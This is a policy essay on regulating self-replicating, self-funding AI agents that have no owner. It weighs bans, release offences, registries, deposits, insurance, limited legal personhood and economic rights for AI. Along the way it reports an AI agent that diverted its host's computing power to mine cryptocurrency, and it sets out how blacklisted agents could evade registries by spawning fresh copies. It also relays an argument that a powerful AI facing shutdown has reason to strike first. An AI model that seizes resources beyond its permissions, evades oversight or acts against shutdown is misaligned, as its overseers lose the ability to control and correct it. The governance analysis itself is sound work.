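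Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their rules as the danger grew. In its account, Anthropic's 2023 policy treated autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards. The company downgraded the trigger to a "checkpoint" in late 2024 and dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds in February 2026. OpenAI made replication a research topic, so the ability to replicate would no longer bar a model from release.

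The article is right that both companies loosened their rules, but wrong that they did so in step with the models' improvement. Anthropic introduced the checkpoint in October 2024 and explained that a model that reached it would get more testing, but not automatically stricter safeguards. OpenAI made its change in April 2025. Both changes came before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which scored 6% in Palisade's tests. Only the removal in February 2026 came during the rise to 81%, and it probably had little immediate effect because Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 safeguards to its strongest models since May 2025. It applied them because of the risk that the models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

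The article also claims that no jurisdiction requires companies to disclose that a model can replicate, which is nearly right. California makes developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and companies that sign the European code report to regulators, but neither California nor the code requires a company to publish a replication score.

Restoring the old thresholds would help, because a company that finds its model can replicate would have to protect the weights better before going further. But it would do nothing about models like Qwen, whose weights are already public.

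### A ban that leaves out copying

The toughest proposal before the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar in September 2026. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

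Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying weaker systems that have even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason names two, automating AI research and hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and a system modifying its own functions. Common Dreams reports that the bill also targets the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which is probably the sixth.

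None of these traits is an AI's ability to copy itself or pay its own way. The bill would still cover many self-sustaining populations, because it would outlaw the models they run on. A worm needs a model that can hack, and an automaton can rewrite its own code. But Ines's subtitlers, which rent servers and never edit themselves, might have none of the six traits if their model were weak enough. The bill would also outlaw a company's coding assistant if its model could hack, even if the assistant never left the company's account.

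Reason concludes that the bill would ban AI already in use. That reading is fair, because the sponsors say in their press release that current models hack into computers and automate research. The bill's main fault as a way to prevent ownerless agents is that it would ban models based on what they can do, regardless of who is running them and who could stop them.

The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for a person and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for a company. Reason notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. That bill would presumably not cover hacking or resisting shutdown, the traits that matter most for an escaped population.

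Other bills mention self-replication, but none would make it an offence. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a federal testing programme, and a report to Congress would cover any self-replication capabilities the tests found. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it. Common Dreams also mentions a Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write voluntary guidelines for deploying agents.

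### Making it a crime to launch and leave

In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) argues from existing criminal law that creating AI systems that could go rogue and kill people is endangerment. He wants prosecutors to consider charging anyone who builds such systems or encourages them to go rogue. He also calls for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating the chips it needs. Krueger is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

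Krueger doesn't discuss self-funding agents, though one of his examples comes close. In March 2026 a Chinese AI agent reportedly diverted computing power from the system it ran on to mine cryptocurrency, and its developers had no legal duty to report the incident. The shutdown he proposes would keep future agents from becoming more capable, but it would not remove the open-weight models people have already downloaded unless governments also took away the chips those models run on.

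Endangerment laws would fit most ownerless agents poorly. In the United States they typically require a risk of death or serious injury, which a prosecutor could hardly show for an agent that makes subtitles. Computer-crime law is more useful against worms. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that copied itself much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted him, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to get into the computers without permission, not that he meant to damage them. But an agent that rents its servers doesn't break into anything, so launching and abandoning it violates no obvious law until it harms someone.

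Wildlife law has a better model for the missing offence. Since 1981 it has been a crime in Great Britain to release a non-native animal into the wild, or let one escape, whether or not the animal does any damage. People who took all reasonable steps to prevent the release or escape have a defence. The equivalent offence for AI would be launching an agent that controls its own money and can start copies, without keeping a working way to stop the agent and all its copies.

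Ines would commit this offence on the day she gave up control. A court would not have to work out whether an advertisement for a fake loan, posted two years later, came from anything she designed, which is the attribution problem Qu and colleagues describe. The OpenLife researchers would not be committing the offence, because they could halt any of their agents. Neither would an owner whose agent was stolen, if she had protected it sensibly.

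Qu and colleagues expect regulation to reduce launches by law-abiding people but not to eliminate anonymous ones. They are right about criminal gangs, who already risk prison for fraud, so another charge would hardly deter them. But the wealthy people who told Dean Ball about their plans have a lot to lose, and an artist who releases a swarm as a performance usually wants credit for it. Making release an offence would probably deter several of these people.

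### Registering agents that have no owner

Ball disagrees, arguing in Hyperdimensional that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, that some may be useful, and that the law should make them identifiable instead of banning them all. The lasting identifiers he proposes would also cover agents with no human behind them. Lawful agents could trade, while a registry would blacklist criminal ones and the authorities would freeze their assets.

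Ball would also keep ownerless agents out of parts of the economy. He doesn't want them buying every house on his block and bulldozing them, so he would restrict their purchases of real estate and their control of physical equipment. An agent that could drive a bulldozer would be allowed to do so only if a human was responsible for it.

Registration is hard to enforce because an agent can easily replace its identity. Social Security numbers work partly because people can't quickly copy themselves. A blacklisted agent could start a copy, give it whatever money the authorities had not yet frozen, and have it register as a new agent.

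One answer Ball suggests is to attach the identifier to the model. If agents running a particular model committed enough crimes, the registry would blacklist every self-sovereign agent on that model worldwide. He calls a threshold of one crime a thought exercise. He expects AI agents to do most AI research soon, and thinks this rule would give them a reason to align their successors well.

A company could abuse this system by committing crimes with a competitor's model. A threshold set as a fixed number of crimes would also penalize widely used models. If one agent in 10,000 commits fraud regardless of its model, a model with a million agents has 100 offenders and a model with 10,000 agents has one. The threshold would have to be a rate, so the registry would need to know how many agents ran each model. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, the registry would also have to decide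 when a modified copy counted as a different model.

A deposit would be simpler. Suppose each agent had to leave $10,000 with the registry and lost it if blacklisted. An agent would then have to expect more than $10,000 from a fraud to make being blacklisted worthwhile. The deposit would also slow copying. A parent with $29 a day to spare could launch a copy every 5.8 days without the deposit, but would need 351 days to save for a registered one. Very few ownerless agents could pay the deposit, and the rest would have to stop or carry on illegally, as they would under a ban.

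### Is a ban like drug prohibition?

Ball opposes a full ban mainly because he thinks agents that cannot work in the legitimate economy would turn to crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which he says made the drug trade more harmful.

Drug prohibition fails largely because people who want heroin cannot buy a legal equivalent, so they pay criminals high prices, which attract more criminals. If a law banned ownerless AI agents that sell subtitles, customers would buy subtitles from agents with owners instead. Sellers could not charge a premium for illegal subtitles, so they would have no reason to break the ban.

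Some customers would want an agent because it has no owner. They include people whose government censors them and people buying phishing kits or harassment, who like a supplier that police cannot question. The criminals would want such a supplier whether or not the law banned it, and letting ownerless agents do lawful work would not reduce their demand. The speculators who bought Spore.fun's coins and the stranger who bought an AI's book for $5 were paying partly for the novelty of dealing with an autonomous machine. Such buyers might pay more for a forbidden one, but they are a small market.

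Ball's argument is stronger on the supply side, because it concerns agents that already exist and need money. Imagine 1,000 ownerless agents, of which 100 live by crime and 900 by lawful work. A ban reduces the number that people launch to a share $s$ of what it was, and a share $c$ of the lawful agents that remain turn to crime when they lose their income. The others run out of money. The ban reduces the number of criminal agents if

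$$s\,(100 + 900c) < 100$$

If the ban halves launches, it reduces crime as long as fewer than one lawful agent in nine starts breaking the law. If it prevents only a tenth of launches, the limit is about one in 80, and Ball would probably be right. Nobody has measured what share of launches a ban would prevent or what share of lawful agents would turn to crime. Models differ greatly in how readily they break rules, and an agent that refuses to commit fraud would stop operating.

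The calculation assumes that lawful work pays. If competition drives pay down to subsistence, as Ball expects, legal status would give agents little reason to stay honest. Legal status would also let successful lawful agents multiply, and some of their descendants could turn to crime later, when the population was larger.

A ban could also let an ownerless agent become lawful if a person or company agreed to take responsibility for it within, say, 30 days. Drug law never offered sellers a similar option. If the agent's work is worth anything, someone can take it on and keep the profit. That would remove much of the pressure that worries Ball, though not for agents whose training or instructions make them avoid having an owner.

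### An agent that a court can sue

American agency law, the rules about people who act for others, cannot deal with an agent whose owner has left. Kolt quotes the standard definition, in which one party agrees that another shall act on its behalf and under its control, and the other consents. Once Ines walks away, nobody fills her role. Courts today look for a human or company instead. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product-liability suit over a teenager's suicide go ahead against a chatbot's developers, without treating the chatbot as a party.

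In a 1992 article that Kolt calls seminal, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum discussed whether an AI system could itself be a legal party. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited version of the idea, in which the law would treat a self-sovereign agent a little like a corporation so that victims have someone with assets whom a court can order to pay or to stop. People could sue the agent, courts could fine it, and it would have to carry insurance or post a bond, but it would not gain anything resembling human rights. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, so neither state could adopt this version without changing its law.

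Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could shield the people who launch agents from liability. Suppose Ines registers her subtitling agents as a legal person with $500 in its wallet, takes 30% of its earnings for two years, and then leaves. If the agents do $50,000 of damage, the victims can collect only $500, and Ines keeps her share of the earnings.

To prevent this, Qu and colleagues want enforceable obligations attached to the agent's assets, so that a court could freeze or seize those assets. People who materially helped with the launch or profited from it would remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards. In Ines's case, the victims could sue her for the remaining $49,500. Holding such people liable would be a good rule even if agents had no legal personhood, because victims could recover money from a human. The rule is weakest when the launcher took no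 money and is hard to find.

Requiring insurance would probably do more than a right to sue. An agent can move its money in seconds, long before a court reaches a judgment, but an insurer can't disappear as easily. No sensible insurer would cover an agent's frauds without seeing its logs, limiting its spending and being able to stop it. An insured agent would therefore have a company that answers for it financially and can switch it off, which is most of what an accountable owner does. If no insurer would cover it, the requirement would work as a ban.

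So limited personhood adds little for an agent that is supervised well enough to be insured. It would be more useful for agents that lose their owners by accident. When a developer dies, a court could appoint someone to manage the agent's money, pay its debts and shut it down, as an executor does with an estate.

### Property and contracts for AI

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make a more ambitious argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which concerns future AI systems that are powerful and have goals of their own. People can shut down or retrain such a system at any time, and it cannot trust a promise that they won't, so it has a reason to strike first. People know this, so they have a reason to act before it does. Both sides would do better by leaving each other alone, but neither can rely on the other to do so, a situation that game theorists call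 a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein propose to change the incentives by letting AI systems make enforceable contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. The AI systems would need property rights because a contract would be worthless to them if people could confiscate their earnings. People and AI systems could then start with small trades, in which neither side risks much. As trade continued, each side would have more to lose from a fight.

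The argument applies rather well to a self-sustaining agent, which has to value future income to stay in business. Suppose an agent earns $29 a day after costs. If defenders remove such agents at a rate of 0.10 a day, it can expect to last ten days and earn $290 more by honest work, so it would gain more from a $1,000 fraud. If the law admitted it and its expected life rose to 1,000 days, honest work would be worth $29,000, which is too much to risk for $1,000.

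But the argument works only if the agent can earn enough by staying honest. If competition leaves the agent in the same example with ten cents a day instead of $29, even 1,000 days of honesty are worth only $100. The agent must also be unable to escape punishment by passing its money to a new copy, so economic rights depend on something like Ball's registry or a deposit. The law would also need a quick way to distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones, or it would help the dishonest ones survive longer too.

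There is also little need to make peace with today's agents. Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights because conflict with a powerful AI would be terrible for both sides, but a thousand subtitling agents pose no such threat. If agents did become that powerful, giving them property might help keep the peace, but it would also give them more resources if peace failed.

Human fortunes tend to break up as people spend the money or leave it to several heirs, but an agent that never dies and puts all its surplus into more copies could keep growing as long as it made a profit. English and American law traditionally limited how long a trust could tie up property after its founder's death, partly to stop the dead from controlling too much of the economy. A law that let ownerless agents own property would need a similar limit, perhaps on how much an agent and all its descendants could hold in total.

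### Measures that all four could accept

The four positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest. The combinations in this table are inferred from the reasons the proponents give, and none of the proponents has endorsed them.

| Measure | Forbid (Krueger) | Register (Ball) | Limited personhood (Qu and colleagues) | Economic rights (Salib and Goldstein) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiers for agents that rent powerful processors | Yes, as a minimum | Yes | Yes, so that victims know whom to sue | Yes, since a contract needs known parties |
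| Freezing the assets of agents that commit crimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a court orders it |
| Liability for people who launch agents they cannot stop | Yes, including prison | Probably | Yes | Probably, unless the agent can pay for the harm itself |
| Duty to report agents that escape or copy themselves | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Ban on all ownerless agents | Yes | No | They doubt it would eliminate them | No |
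| Property rights that agents can enforce against people | No | Limited | Limited | Yes |

The first four rows alone would change a lot. An agent with no identifier could not lawfully rent a powerful processor, and hosts would have a simple reason to refuse it. If the law made the release itself an offence, a person who launched an agent and left would be liable even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Reports of escapes would give governments evidence of how often they happen, which they now lack. A regulator could do all of this without settling whether an AI can be a legal person.

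The remaining dispute is whether an agent may register an identifier in its own name. A legislature could begin by accepting only people and companies, and let agents register in their own names later if that proved useful. Ball would object that unregistered agents would turn to crime in the meantime. But few ownerless agents exist, and none is known to support itself by honest work, so the rule would push almost none into crime today. That number would grow only if more were launched despite the law.

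Salib and Goldstein have a better reason not to wait too long. Their scheme builds trust through small trades while both sides are still weak enough to need it. If governments refused to deal with agents until the agents were powerful, a sudden offer of rights would look like a concession made out of fear, and the agents would have no history of kept promises to judge it by. A government could partly address this concern without freeing any agent, by letting companies run supervised trials in which AI systems earn money, make agreements and see people honour them.
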